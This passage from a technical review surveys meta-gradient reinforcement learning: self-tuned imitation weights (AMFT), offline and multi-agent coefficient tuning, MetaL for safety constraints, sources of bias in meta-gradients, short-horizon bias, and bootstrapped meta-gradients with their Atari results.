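where ∇ denotes a gradient with respect to the model's weights. The formula compares two possible steps. Suppose that a model has two weights, that a pure imitation step would change them by (0.3, 0.1) and that a pure reward step would change them by (0.1, 0.4). If the gradient of the validation reward is (1, 0.5), the imitation step adds about 0.35 to that reward and the reward step adds 0.30. The derivative is the difference, 0.05, so m rises. Imitation therefore keeps its weight only as long as it helps the model answer held-out problems correctly. (The formula assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step.)

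A second rule changes m between the periodic meta-gradient updates. It compares the policy's entropy with a target, set to the average entropy after a short initial phase of imitation. The stated aim is to strengthen imitation when the entropy is too high and weaken it when the entropy is too low. But the printed update adds a multiple of the target minus the current entropy, which would do the reverse. Either the formula has a sign error or the explanation is wrong.

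The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and on three tests of general reasoning.

| Training method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.1% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 54.6% |
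| SRFT (balance set by entropy) | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| AMFT | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| AMFT without the meta-gradient | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| AMFT without the entropy rule | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| AMFT without the initial imitation phase | 56.2% | 58.8% |

AMFT had the highest average in both groups, though its lead over SRFT was small and the SRFT figures come from that method's own paper. Removing the meta-gradient lowered the mathematics score by 4.3 points, and removing the entropy rule lowered it by 6.3. With the meta-gradient alone, the model scored only 0.4 points more in mathematics than one trained in two separate stages. The meta-gradient thus contributed to the result, but most of the benefit depended on the hand-written entropy rule, whose direction is unclear.

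During training, m smoothly shifted the objective from mostly imitation to mostly reward. A hand-written schedule could follow the same path, but the ablations in the table do not include one.

The advantage was larger on tasks with images. In one, a model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in a harder test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. AMFT solved 45.8% of the problems on this test, and the best competing method solved 35.2%. On a version with cards of an unfamiliar colour, AMFT reached a 60% success rate after about 15,800 attempted solutions, compared with 22,400 for the same competitor.

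### Coefficients in offline learning and preferences in a team

In September 2026, Cho and colleagues used the critic to evaluate each trial update, because their offline agents cannot collect new experience. They started from TD3+BC, which uses one actor both to choose actions and to supply the next actions used to compute the critic's targets. They split it into two actors, each with its own coefficient for how strongly it follows the critic rather than the recorded behaviour. For the actor that chooses actions, the outer loss rewards a rise in the critic's estimate and penalises updates over which the critic's gradient changes sharply. For the other actor, the outer loss penalises changes in the critic's targets.

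Only the two coefficients are tuned, but the critic used to evaluate them is a less stable standard than a fixed return, because it is still learning and may be wrong about actions that rarely occur in the data. The average score across 15 simulated tasks still rose from 61.2 to 83.0, compared with 77.6 for the best competing methods. When Cho and colleagues retrained the agents with both coefficients fixed at their final learned values, the average was 78.4, so good constants accounted for most of the gain in these tasks.

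These scores used the best of three outer step sizes for each task. With a step size of 0.0003 for every task, the averages for the two groups of tasks imply an overall score of about 78, so much of the lead over competing methods depended on choosing the step size separately for each task.

The outer loop can also tune how each member of a team weighs the team's aims. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) trained teams of two or three agents to complete a task while using little energy. A fixed team preference sets how much each aim matters, for example half and half. Each agent also has its own preference, which the outer loop can change freely as long as the weights are positive and sum to 1. One agent might learn mainly from its effect on the task and another mainly from its effect on energy use.

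The algorithm estimates an agent's effect on each aim by comparing how well the team did with how well it would have done, on average, if that agent had drawn a different action from its policy while the others acted as before. The inner loop combines these estimates using the agent's own preference. The outer loop then evaluates the updated policies on new experience using the team preference, and corrects each agent's preference with a one-step meta-gradient.

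Learning the preferences helped only slightly. In the better of two versions, a network chose a new preference for each agent at every step. The solutions from this version covered 0.4% to 1.6% more of the range of possible trade-offs than those from the same method without learned preferences. On three of the four tasks, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

### Safety constraints

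Some aims are limits, such as keeping a robot's joints below a certain speed. A standard way to train with a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward R and adjust the penalty's size automatically. The agent trains on R − pC, where C is 1 when the agent breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and p is called the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises as long as violations exceed the permitted level. If no policy can keep violations to that level, p keeps rising until avoiding them outweighs the task.

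Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, used meta-gradients to control this process. Their method, MetaL, tunes the speed at which the multiplier changes:

p′ = max(0, p + aeˣ(J − β))

J is the average level of violations, β is the permitted level, and a is a fixed step size. The meta-parameter is x, so the outer loop influences the multiplier p only indirectly. The limit β and the definition of a violation stay fixed.

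The outer loss is the critic's squared error on held-out data:

(R − p′C + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A))²

where Q is the critic's estimate of the return after an action. This loss contains p′, the very multiplier whose speed the outer loop is tuning, whereas Xu and colleagues kept every setting of their outer loss fixed. Calian and colleagues tried other outer losses and chose this one because it worked best, while the actor's loss alone worked worst. They argue that the agent needs an accurate critic to learn a good policy.

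When violations are too frequent, a larger x raises p′ faster and so lowers the critic's target wherever the agent breaks the constraint. If the critic's prediction is above the target, this increases the error, so the outer loop reduces x. If the prediction is below the target, the outer loop increases x. (This ignores the effect through the critic's own update, which should be small because the critic's step size is 0.0001.) Whether x rises or falls therefore depends on the sign of the critic's error, so the outer loop may slow the penalty's growth even while the agent is breaking the limit.

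This happened in one of two experiments in which the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. In the first, the agent could solve the task within the limit. At the start, when violations were frequent, x rose and the multiplier adapted quickly. The multiplier then settled as violations fell to the permitted level. In the second, the agent could not solve the task without breaking the limit. Violations stayed high, but x fell, and the multiplier almost stopped changing. The agent then maximised its reward at this nearly constant penalty and kept a reasonable score. The standard method led to fewer violations but a poor score.

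Calian and colleagues tested MetaL on four simulated bodies with various limits, some impossible to meet. The table gives averages over all conditions. Returns go up to 1,000, and the overshoot is how far average violations exceeded the permitted level.

| Method | Return | Overshoot | Return − 1,000 × overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Constant multiplier of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
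| Constant multiplier of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Standard adjusted multiplier | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

MetaL halved the overshoot compared with no penalty and gave up less than 1% of the return, but it left about 40% more overshoot than the standard method. The two methods performed about equally well on tasks where the agent could meet the limit, so the difference comes mainly from the harder conditions. A constant multiplier of 0.1 came close to MetaL on average, but it failed completely on one version of the humanoid task, and engineers would have to know in advance to choose 0.1.

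A second method, MeSh, came closer to a learned reward. A network set the size of the penalty at each step and could add a further reward or penalty, and a separate critic trained without these changes evaluated the result. MeSh performed worse than MetaL.

The ranking in the last column depends on how heavily violations are weighted. Calian and colleagues intended MetaL for limits that an agent may break without catastrophe, such as a target for energy use. Their weight of 1,000 makes return and overshoot roughly equally important. If violations counted about 3.4 times as heavily, a constant multiplier of 1 would rank above MetaL, and at about 3.7 times the standard method would too.

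## Errors that send the meta-gradient in the wrong direction

In MetaL, an error in the critic could slow the growth of a penalty while the agent was still breaking the limit. Ordinary self-tuning also depends on a critic, because the outer loss needs an estimate of the rewards that follow the sampled experience. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) points out that agents usually take this estimate from a critic trained for a different discount factor. This mismatch can push γ down when it should go up. Further errors arise because the outer loop looks only a few updates ahead and works from limited data.

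### A critic trained for the wrong discount factor

The outer loss evaluates the updated policy at γ′. If the sampled experience ends after one step, the return it needs is

G′ = R + γ′v_γ′(S′)

where v_γ′ is the value function at γ′. But the agent has only one critic, and the inner loop trains it at γ. In practice, the outer loop therefore computes R + γ′v_γ(S′).

Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 forever, with γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99. The true value at γ′ is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A critic that is perfectly accurate at γ predicts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the outer loop's estimate after one real reward is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. With 20 real rewards, the length of the Atari trajectories, the estimate rises only to 26.4, of which the rewards contribute 18.2 and the critic 8.2.

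An error that is the same for every action does little harm, because it cancels out of the policy term on average. In this example all actions are equally good, so each advantage should be 0, but the borrowed critic makes it 10.9 − 10 = 0.9. The harm comes from the critic undervaluing late rewards more than early ones, which can reverse the ranking of two actions.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 2. At the outer loop's discount of γ′ = 0.99, waiting is worth 1.81, so it is the better choice. But if the outer loop uses a critic trained at γ = 0.9, that critic values the agent's position after one step of waiting at 2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.77. Discounting this by 0.99 still gives about 0.77, which is less than the early reward of 1. A higher γ in the inner update would have made waiting more likely, which the outer loop scores as a worse policy, so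 it lowers γ.

This error reinforces itself. The outer loss favours waiting only if 0.99 × 2γ⁹ is above 1, so γ must be above about 0.927. Below that value, the outer loss favours the early reward, even though its own discount factor is 0.99, and each reduction in γ makes the critic more short-sighted.

Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre demonstrated this error in Discounting Chain, a small test problem in which the agent's first action has effects that appear only much later. They started γ at 0.95, kept it between 0.9 and 1, and set γ′ = 1. They also set λ′ = 0, so the outer return contained one real reward and took the rest from value estimates. To rule out ordinary critic errors, they gave the agent exact values for γ instead of learned ones. Over ten random seeds, both the standard meta-gradient agent and a bootstrapped version, whose outer loss pulls the agent towards a copy of itself that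 has trained for longer, failed to raise γ and settled on the myopic policy. When the outer loss used the exact values for γ′ instead, both versions raised γ and found the best policy.

When exact values are unavailable, the remedy is to add a second output, or head, to the critic's network and train it to predict the return at γ′. The outer loss uses this head, and the inner loss keeps using the original one. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre block the second head's gradients from reaching the shared layers, so training it does not disturb the rest of the agent. The second head adds little computation, but it must rely on features that the network learned for other purposes and learn from the long, noisy returns that a lower γ is meant to avoid.

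They tested this version on Snake, a game in which the agent collects apples on a six-by-six grid without running into its own body. γ started at 0.8, a horizon of only about five steps, and γ′ was again 1. Over ten seeds, agents with and without the second head both reached the maximum return, but with it γ rose faster and the agent learned faster. The standard agent probably succeeded here because the outer return included up to five real rewards, instead of one, before the critic's estimate.

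Normalizing the advantages in each batch to average zero does not remove the bias in the meta-gradient, because subtracting the same number from every advantage does not correct their ranking. When Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre tried this with one seed in each environment, the advantages looked correct but the meta-gradient was still biased.

Both experiments started with an unusually low γ, chosen to make the bias more visible, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. STACX started with γ at 0.99, much closer to its γ′ of 0.995. With a constant reward of 1 and 20-step trajectories, the outer return would still be far off, at about 110 instead of 200. Yet in the James Bond run, the acting policy's γ reached γ′. The bootstrapped agent still scored below humans on Bowling, Skiing and Solaris, three Atari games with long-delayed rewards. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre suggest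 that their correction could help on these games, but they did not test it there.

This bias remains even if the critic receives the current γ as an input, as in Xu and colleagues' work, because a critic that has adapted perfectly to γ is still wrong for γ′. An agent with this input could instead evaluate its critic at γ′, without a second head. The estimate would be unreliable if γ had never been close to γ′ during training, which is when the correction matters most.

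### Looking several updates ahead

In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet and colleagues measured the effect of computing the meta-gradient over more than one update. From the current weights, the agent makes n trial updates with the same settings, collecting new experience for each. The outer loop tests the agent after the last update and differentiates through all n. The agent then keeps only the first update. Its training rule is therefore the same for every n, and only the quality of the meta-gradient changes.

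They first used the ten-step chain on which Xu and colleagues had tuned a separate γ for each state. To remove noise, they averaged 256 meta-gradients at every step of training. The agent learned faster and predicted better when the meta-gradient looked five or ten updates ahead instead of one. In a second experiment, they used the average meta-gradient over 40 updates as the closest practical approximation to the ideal one. Looking more updates ahead brought the average meta-gradient closer to this reference but made individual estimates vary more.

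A real agent cannot average hundreds of meta-gradients at every step, so this noise affects it in full. The table shows results for A2C on a 12-by-12 version of Snake, where the maximum return is 143. The outer loop tuned γ, λ and the weights on the value and entropy terms. Returns are means over three seeds, with standard deviations. The last column gives the standard deviation of the meta-gradient relative to that of the one-update version.

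| Updates ahead | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 ± 3 | – |
| 1 | 85 ± 28 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 ± 15 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 ± 7 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 ± 9 | 23.5 |
| 1 to 3, mixed | 115 ± 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 5, mixed | 113 ± 12 | 2.6 |

Among the unmixed versions, looking ahead three updates worked best, and looking ahead ten gave almost no benefit. Of the four settings, γ appeared most closely related to performance. It adapted slowly both when n was too small and when the meta-gradient was too noisy.

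The noise probably grows because each later update multiplies the effect of an early one by the matrix I + ∂f/∂θ. If this matrix stretches some direction by 30% each time, then after ten updates the first update's contribution and any noise in it are 1.3⁹, or nearly 11, times as large in that direction. Bonnet and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, based on a worst case in which the matrix is the same at every update.

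Their remedy mixes meta-gradients of different depths. The meta-gradient computed i updates ahead gets a weight proportional to κⁱ⁻¹, where κ is between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. They set κ so that 1/(1−κ) = n. For n = 3, this gives κ = 2/3 and weights of 47%, 32% and 21%. The λ-return uses the same idea. With three updates, mixing left the return about the same and reduced the standard deviation of the meta-gradient by a factor of 2.7.

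The one-update version may have performed worse than the three-update version partly by chance, since there were three seeds and its standard deviation was 28. The agent with fixed settings used γ = 0.99, and Bonnet and colleagues later found that a higher γ performs better, so some of its deficit comes from a poorly chosen γ. Because of the look-ahead, the method with n = 3 uses four batches of experience for each update it keeps, and the table does not account for the additional game steps.

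In supervised learning, the outer loop can avoid the short horizon. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that computes how a fully trained model's output depends on its training setup, such as the learning rate at each step. This works because engineers can rerun the training with a corrected setup. A self-tuning agent can't wait for the end of training, because it has to correct its settings while it is still learning.

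### Experience that depends on the settings

Looking further ahead introduces an error that doesn't occur in training on a fixed data set. An agent's weights determine its actions, and its actions determine the experience it learns from next. For example, a valuable reward might follow an action the agent rarely tries. A higher entropy weight in the first update makes the agent try this action more often, so the next batch is more likely to contain the reward, and the second update can learn from it.

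Standard software differentiates through both updates but treats the second batch as fixed. The resulting meta-gradient includes the effect of the entropy weight on what the agent learned from that batch but omits the effect on which data the agent collected, so it undervalues exploration.

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, study a correction for this sampling bias. For each batch D that an intermediate policy collects, it adds the term

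R (∂log p(D|θ′)/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη)

where p(D|θ′) is the probability of collecting that batch with weights θ′, and R is the return of a later policy. If a batch leads to a good later policy, the correction favours settings that make such a batch more likely. Most meta-gradient algorithms omit it, including those of Xu's and Zheng's groups.

Self-tuning with a single inner update does not have this bias. The agent collected its first batch with the current weights, which the one-step method treats as fixed, and the ordinary policy term already accounts for the updated policy's effect on the test batch. The bias does appear after one update in multi-task methods such as MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which searches for initial weights from which an agent can learn a new task in a few updates. In these methods the initial weights are the meta-parameters, so they affect even the first batch.

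Vuorio and colleagues tested the correction on bandit problems with 30 options. In each lifetime, the agent made 29 updates, each based on ten samples. The outer loop tuned one learning rate for the first eight updates and another for the rest, and it could restart the agent on new problems after each lifetime. The meta-gradient moved the learning rates away from a local optimum without the correction, but with it they converged to the same point as when the outer loop estimated the gradient by trying slightly different learning rates.

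The correction makes the meta-gradient noisier. It sums a term for every trajectory in the inner batch, because each trajectory influenced the update and thus all later rewards, so its variance grows with the size of that batch. In ordinary training, a larger batch gives a more precise gradient because the algorithm averages over it. In one bandit test, the fully corrected meta-gradient through 79 updates had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the uncorrected version through one update. Part of the gap arose because the one-update meta-gradient was about ten times too small.

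The correction is also inexact when the outer loop covers only part of a lifetime. In that case it increased the bias in some of the bandit tests, though the tuned learning rates still tended to end up better. In a small grid world where the outer loop tuned the entropy weight, the number of updates covered mattered most. The correction seemed to help when that number was small and made learning very slow when it was large. Evolution strategies, which estimate the gradient by trying random variations of the settings, learned quickly there but then became unstable. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that every estimator they tried has severe drawbacks.

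Researchers have found the same trade-off in many tasks. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), leaving out the correction can hurt performance, but noise in the unbiased estimate is often the bigger problem.

### Noisy updates

The agent computes each inner update from a limited batch, so the new weights contain errors. Even if these errors average out to zero, the errors they cause in the meta-gradient may not. Suppose an exact update would produce a single weight θ′ = 1, and the gradient of the outer loss at any weight is θ′². The correct gradient is then 1. If noise moves the weight to 0 or 2 with equal probability, the weight still averages 1, but the gradient is 0 or 4, which averages 2. Liu and colleagues call this compositional bias, because it comes from using one noisy estimate inside another calculation.

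More data reduces this error. Four times as much experience typically halves the noise, so the weight would be 0.5 or 1.5, the average gradient would be 1.25, and the error would fall from 1 to 0.25. Liu and colleagues prove only a weaker guarantee, an upper limit on the error that halves when the amount of data quadruples. For a multi-task method based on MAML, *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) proves a tighter limit that falls to a quarter, as the error does in this example.

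The limit on compositional bias also rises with the number of inner updates K, in proportion to (1 + αc)ᴷ − 1, where α is the step size and c measures how quickly the inner gradient changes with the weights. At αc = 0.1, the limit is about 16 times as high for ten updates as for one. Using more inner updates reduces the error from ignoring later effects but allows more compositional bias.

Liu and colleagues saw signs of the problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent differentiates through its opponent's next learning step. The method failed when it estimated that step from 128 samples and succeeded with 1,024. A larger batch also reduces ordinary noise, so the comparison does not show how much of the failure was due to bias. In other experiments, they enlarged the effective batch by reusing older experience with importance weights, and performance improved.

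### Which errors matter in a single lifetime

Whether compositional bias is an error depends on what the meta-gradient is supposed to measure. Liu and colleagues compare the agent's meta-gradient with that of an ideal agent that makes exact updates. Vuorio and colleagues use the actual agent as the standard, because it will keep learning from small, noisy batches and the outer loop should choose settings that work well under those conditions. By this standard, the right answer in the numerical example is 2, not 1.

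The same disagreement arises over meta-gradients taken through several updates, which contain second derivatives of the inner loss. Liu and colleagues argue that standard software gets these derivatives wrong because it ignores how the weights affect the distribution of experience. On Atari games, they tuned γ and λ by looking three updates ahead and found that correcting the second derivatives substantially improved scores. Without the correction, self-tuning could do worse than A2C with fixed settings. Vuorio and colleagues prove that corrections of this kind add bias if the agent learns from sampled batches, and in their bandit problems one such correction moved the settings away from the optimum. The Atari result is consistent with the proof, because a biased meta-gradient can still lead to higher scores.

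An agent that tunes γ and λ through one update avoids most of this dispute, because its meta-gradient contains no second derivatives with respect to the weights and there is no intermediate batch whose collection it could ignore. Sampling bias and errors in second derivatives mainly matter for multi-task methods, searches over many lifetimes, and self-tuning agents that look several updates ahead. A one-update agent still ignores later effects, and it still has the wrong-critic bias unless it has a critic for γ′.

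No estimator can fully remove that last error within a single lifetime. Liu and colleagues note that an unbiased gradient of final performance would require information about training that has not happened yet, and the agent cannot restart to get it. The bandit experiments ran many lifetimes, so they do not show what a self-tuning agent could achieve. Liu and colleagues consider it an open question what such an agent is actually optimising.

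## Looking beyond the next update, and coping with a changing environment

The outer loop of a self-tuning agent tests the agent after K inner updates, often just one, so it tends to select settings that improve performance within K updates. Researchers call this short-horizon bias. Better gradient estimates do not remove it, because the outer loss does not measure performance after the K-th update. The bias is especially harmful when the environment changes from time to time, since an agent that stops exploring does well until the next change and then adapts slowly.

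### Short-horizon bias

The clearest analysis of the bias concerns step sizes in supervised learning. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examines a loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, with noisy gradients. A small step size reduces the noise in the steep directions, which lowers the loss at once. It also slows progress in the shallow directions, but the effect on the loss only becomes visible much later.

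Suppose the loss is ½(x² + 0.01y²) and training starts at x = 0 and y = 10, where the loss is 0.5. The gradient in x carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the gradient in y is exact. The step size with the lowest expected loss after one update is about 0.01. A step size of 0.5 raises the expected loss to 0.62, because the noise moves x away from 0. After 1,000 updates, however, the larger step size does better, with an expected loss of 0.17 compared with 0.41 for the smaller one. The smaller step size has moved y less than a tenth of the way to its best value. Nearly all of the 0.17 comes from noise in x, which a smaller step size at the end of training would remove.

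Wu and colleagues show that always choosing the best step size for the next update is also best in the long run if there is no noise, or if all directions are equally steep and equally noisy. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. When they tuned step sizes for real networks, the outer loop set them several orders of magnitude too small, even with a horizon of 100 updates. The networks did far worse than with a fixed step size chosen by hand, and some almost stopped learning. The outer loops had enough time to minimise their own losses well, so the poor results came from the short horizon rather than from poor optimisation.

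The size of the effect depends on the problem. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation* gives a direct comparison on training runs short enough to differentiate through in full.

In these runs of 200 to 1,000 updates, *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) found that a full horizon gave substantially better final results on small numerical data sets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the full horizon made much less difference, possibly because training there gets stuck in similar local optima whatever the horizon.

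In reinforcement learning, the entropy weight raises the same problem. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two objects, one worth +1 and the other −1, and the two values swap from time to time. If it picks the good object 99% of the time, it averages 0.98 per choice. If a higher entropy weight holds it at 90%, it averages only 0.8, but it adapts faster after a swap. For a standard policy with two choices, the average policy-gradient step is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of the preferred choice. This is 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the more random agent's policy initially shifts about nine times as fast. Swaps rarely occur within the few updates that a short-horizon outer loop looks ahead, so its meta-gradient mostly reflects the reward lost to entropy and almost never the benefit of faster adaptation.

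### Bootstrapped meta-gradients

Looking further ahead by raising K makes the meta-gradient noisier, and the outer loop must differentiate through every extra update. In 2021, Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, proposed a way to extend the horizon without differentiating through the additional updates. Each outer step works as follows:

1. The agent makes K inner updates with the current settings η, which gives the weights θ_K. The software keeps track of how θ_K depends on η.
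2. The algorithm continues for L−1 more inner updates with the same settings.
3. It then takes one gradient step on the fixed outer loss. The resulting weights, θ̃, are the target.
4. Treating θ̃ as a constant, the outer loop moves η so that K updates would have brought the agent closer to the target.

For example, a critic may have a single estimate θ. As in the earlier example, two rewards of 1 follow the state, and each inner update moves θ halfway to 1 + γ. With θ = 0, γ = 0.5 and K = 1, the first update gives 0.75. With L = 2, one more inner update gives 1.125, and a step on the fixed loss, halfway to the undiscounted return of 2, gives a target of 1.5625. The agent's estimate of 0.75 is 0.8125 below this target, so the outer loop raises γ. With L = 1, the target would be 1.375 and the gap 0.625, so the push to raise γ would be weaker.

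A bootstrapped meta-gradient uses the weights the agent would reach after more training as a target for its current weights. This differs from the bootstrapping in a λ-return, which uses the agent's value estimate in place of rewards it has not yet observed. An agent can use either without the other. A bootstrapped meta-gradient doesn't remove the bias from a critic trained for the wrong discount factor, since the step on the fixed loss can still rely on that critic.

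The matching function defines how far the agent is from the target. The simplest choice is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, and with it the ordinary meta-gradient turns out to be a special case. Set L = 1 and let the target step have size ½:

θ̃ = θ_K − ½ ∂L′/∂θ_K

With θ̃ held constant, the derivative of the squared distance with respect to η is

−2(θ̃ − θ_K)(dθ_K/dη) = (∂L′/∂θ_K)(dθ_K/dη)

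which is the ordinary meta-gradient after K updates.

Distance between weights is a crude measure of how differently two networks behave, because a small change in one weight can greatly change an agent's behaviour while a large change in another has no effect. For actor-critic agents, the matching function is therefore usually the KL divergence from the target policy to the current one, averaged over sampled states. It is zero whenever the two networks choose actions with the same probabilities, however much their weights differ.

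### What the descent theorem promises

Flennerhag and colleagues prove that for small enough steps there are targets for which the outer update lowers the fixed loss. For the squared distance, a short calculation shows which targets qualify. Let D = dθ_K/dη, let g be the gradient of the fixed loss at θ_K, and let d = θ̃ − θ_K be the direction to the target. An outer step of size β changes the fixed loss of the K-step agent by approximately

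2β (Dᵀg) · (Dᵀd)

The loss falls if this product is negative. If the target is one small gradient step away, d points along −g and the product cannot be positive. With a larger L, d also includes the extra inner updates. These updates follow the tuned loss, so the product is negative only if they also move in a useful direction.

The theorem compares two agents that start from the same weights and make K updates, one using the old η and the other the new η. It does not guarantee that the agent will perform better many updates later, which is the reason for using a large L. The calculation also assumes exact gradients, whereas a real agent has limited data and an imperfect critic.

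*Optimistic Meta-Gradients* (Flennerhag, Zahavy and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that shares several authors with the first, proves convergence for a single task with a convex loss, which has no local minima other than the global one. With ordinary meta-gradients, the guaranteed error after T updates shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Reaching 1/T² requires optimism, which means correcting the meta-parameters with a prediction of the next gradient. Bootstrapped meta-gradients can supply this prediction, because the target shows where training is heading. The proof also requires the update to depend linearly on the meta-parameters, apart from a constant, and it applies to an average of the weights over training. The loss of a deep reinforcement-learning agent is not convex, so the proof explains a possible mechanism but guarantees nothing about Atari. In a non-convex experiment, a 50-layer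 image classifier with tuned step sizes learned faster with optimism than without it.

### Why the target needs a fixed anchor

Without the step on the fixed loss, the tuned rule would supply the whole target, and the outer loop could settle on poor settings. For example, suppose the single-estimate critic has γ = 0, which makes its inner target 1, and its estimate has already reached 1. Further inner updates leave the estimate there, so the distance between it and the target they produce is zero. The outer loop therefore leaves γ unchanged, although the undiscounted value is 2. The same would happen at any other γ once the estimate had reached 1 + γ.

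If the final step moves halfway towards the fixed return of 2, the target becomes 1.5. The agent falls short of this by 0.5, so the outer loop raises γ. The fixed loss is the only part of the target that can distinguish a completely myopic critic from an accurate one.

Until the estimate settles, a target without an anchor rewards faster movement in whatever direction the tuned rule already leads. A bad rule would produce a bad target, and then settings that reach it sooner. The anchor limits this, though with a large L most of the distance to the target may still come from the tuned rule. A larger L therefore extends the horizon but also weakens the influence of the anchor, which is the part engineers control.

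An anchor can also come from parts of the inner loss that the outer loop cannot change. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag et al., 2022) describes targets built from inner updates alone. In most of the paper's experiments, however, the outer loop tuned only how much the agent explored. The rewards and the discount factor of 0.99 stayed fixed, so further inner updates still moved the agent towards the same objective.

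### A grid world whose rewards flip

Flennerhag and colleagues built a small test in which exploration repeatedly becomes useful again. On a five-by-five grid, the agent collects one of two coloured objects. One gives a reward of 1 and the other −1. The agent and both objects then reappear at random positions. Every 100,000 steps, the two rewards swap. The agent has no memory, so after each swap it must relearn its policy by changing its weights. The outer loop tunes the entropy weight.

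Ordinary meta-gradients failed here when the outer loss had no entropy term, as short-horizon bias would predict. Engineers can add one, but they must then choose its weight by hand, and the term partly determines what the outer loop was supposed to learn. Bootstrapped meta-gradients did better than ordinary ones without relying on this term.

That result does not isolate the effect of the longer horizon. As Luketina and colleagues point out, the tuned setting in these experiments depended on the agent's recent rewards, and the original study did not test how much this information contributed. Luketina's team, which included four of the original researchers, ran the same environment without the reward information and found that the bootstrapped agent collected only about 2% more reward than one with ordinary meta-gradients.

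In the same grid world, bootstrapping can also tune a setting that ordinary meta-gradients cannot, the probability ε that a Q-learning agent picks an action at random. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. An update has no useful derivative with respect to ε, but the matching function does, because it compares policies and ε is part of the current policy.

The current policy includes the random choices, while the target policy always takes the action that looks best after more updates. A smaller ε brings the two policies closer in states where the same action will still look best, and a larger ε does so where a different action will. With four actions, the KL divergence is smallest when the probability of departing from the current best action equals the share of states in which the best action is about to change. If that share is 3%, the best ε is 4%, because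 a quarter of the random picks are the current best action. When the rewards swap, the best action soon changes in many states, and the outer loop raises ε. The outer loop doesn't need to differentiate through an update, so K can be 0.

### Atari results in 2021, and what has passed them

For the large test, Flennerhag and colleagues applied bootstrapped meta-gradients to STACX and trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. Their reimplementation of STACX without the method reached a median human-normalised score of about 350%. Adding the method raised the score to about 500% with L = 1 and about 610% with L = 4.

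At L = 1, the target contains no additional updates under the tuned rule, so the first 150 points of this gain come from how the method builds the target and measures the distance to it. The longer horizon at L = 4, which adds three updates, accounts for the other 110 points, or about 42% of the total. Luketina and colleagues explain that matching policies by KL divergence makes the outer problem better conditioned, so the outer loop is less likely to take steps that are far too large for some settings and far too small for others.

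A longer target requires more computation but little extra memory. Moving from L = 1 to L = 4 adds three inner updates to each outer step. The software doesn't differentiate through these updates, as it would if K rose by three, so it can discard their intermediate results.

In 2021, 610% was the best result for an agent that does not plan with a model of its environment, and the conference ICLR named the work an outstanding paper in 2022. Newer agents far outperform that generation. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists scores after 200 million frames under a protocol in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. On James Bond, a human tester scores 303 and Rainbow, an agent from 2017, scores 996, while four later agents score between 14,488 and 52,444. None of the four gets its result from a self-tuned loss. BTR+RISE,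 which adds a recurrent network to an efficient descendant of Rainbow, scores highest.

Meta-gradients have also produced stronger results, but by learning across many agent lifetimes. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Oh and colleagues discovered the DiscoRL rule on Atari, where it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, or 1,386% of the human score. This statistic averages the middle half of the scores, so it isn't directly comparable with a median of 610%.

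### Settings that depend on recent experience

An ordinary self-tuning agent stores each setting as a single number. When the environment changes, the outer loop must gradually move that number to a better value. When the old conditions return, the outer loop must move the number back, because η contains no record that the agent has been in the same situation before.

Luketina and colleagues replaced the number with a function, η = g_ω(c). The context c summarizes recent training, for example by listing the average reward in each of the last ten batches. The function g_ω is a small network, and the outer loop trains its weights ω. If high entropy has helped after earlier drops in reward, the network can raise the entropy weight as soon as rewards drop again.

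They first tested this on Two Colors, the grid world with flipping rewards. The actor-critic agent updated every 16 steps, so it made 6,250 updates between swaps. The richer of two contexts contained the agent's value estimates and their one-step errors as well as its rewards. The table shows, averaged over ten seeds, how much more total reward the agents collected over 10 million steps than an agent with the best fixed entropy weight.

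| Outer loop | No context | Recent rewards | Rich context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-gradient | +4% | +27% | +31% |
| Bootstrapped meta-gradient | +6% | +40% | +44% |

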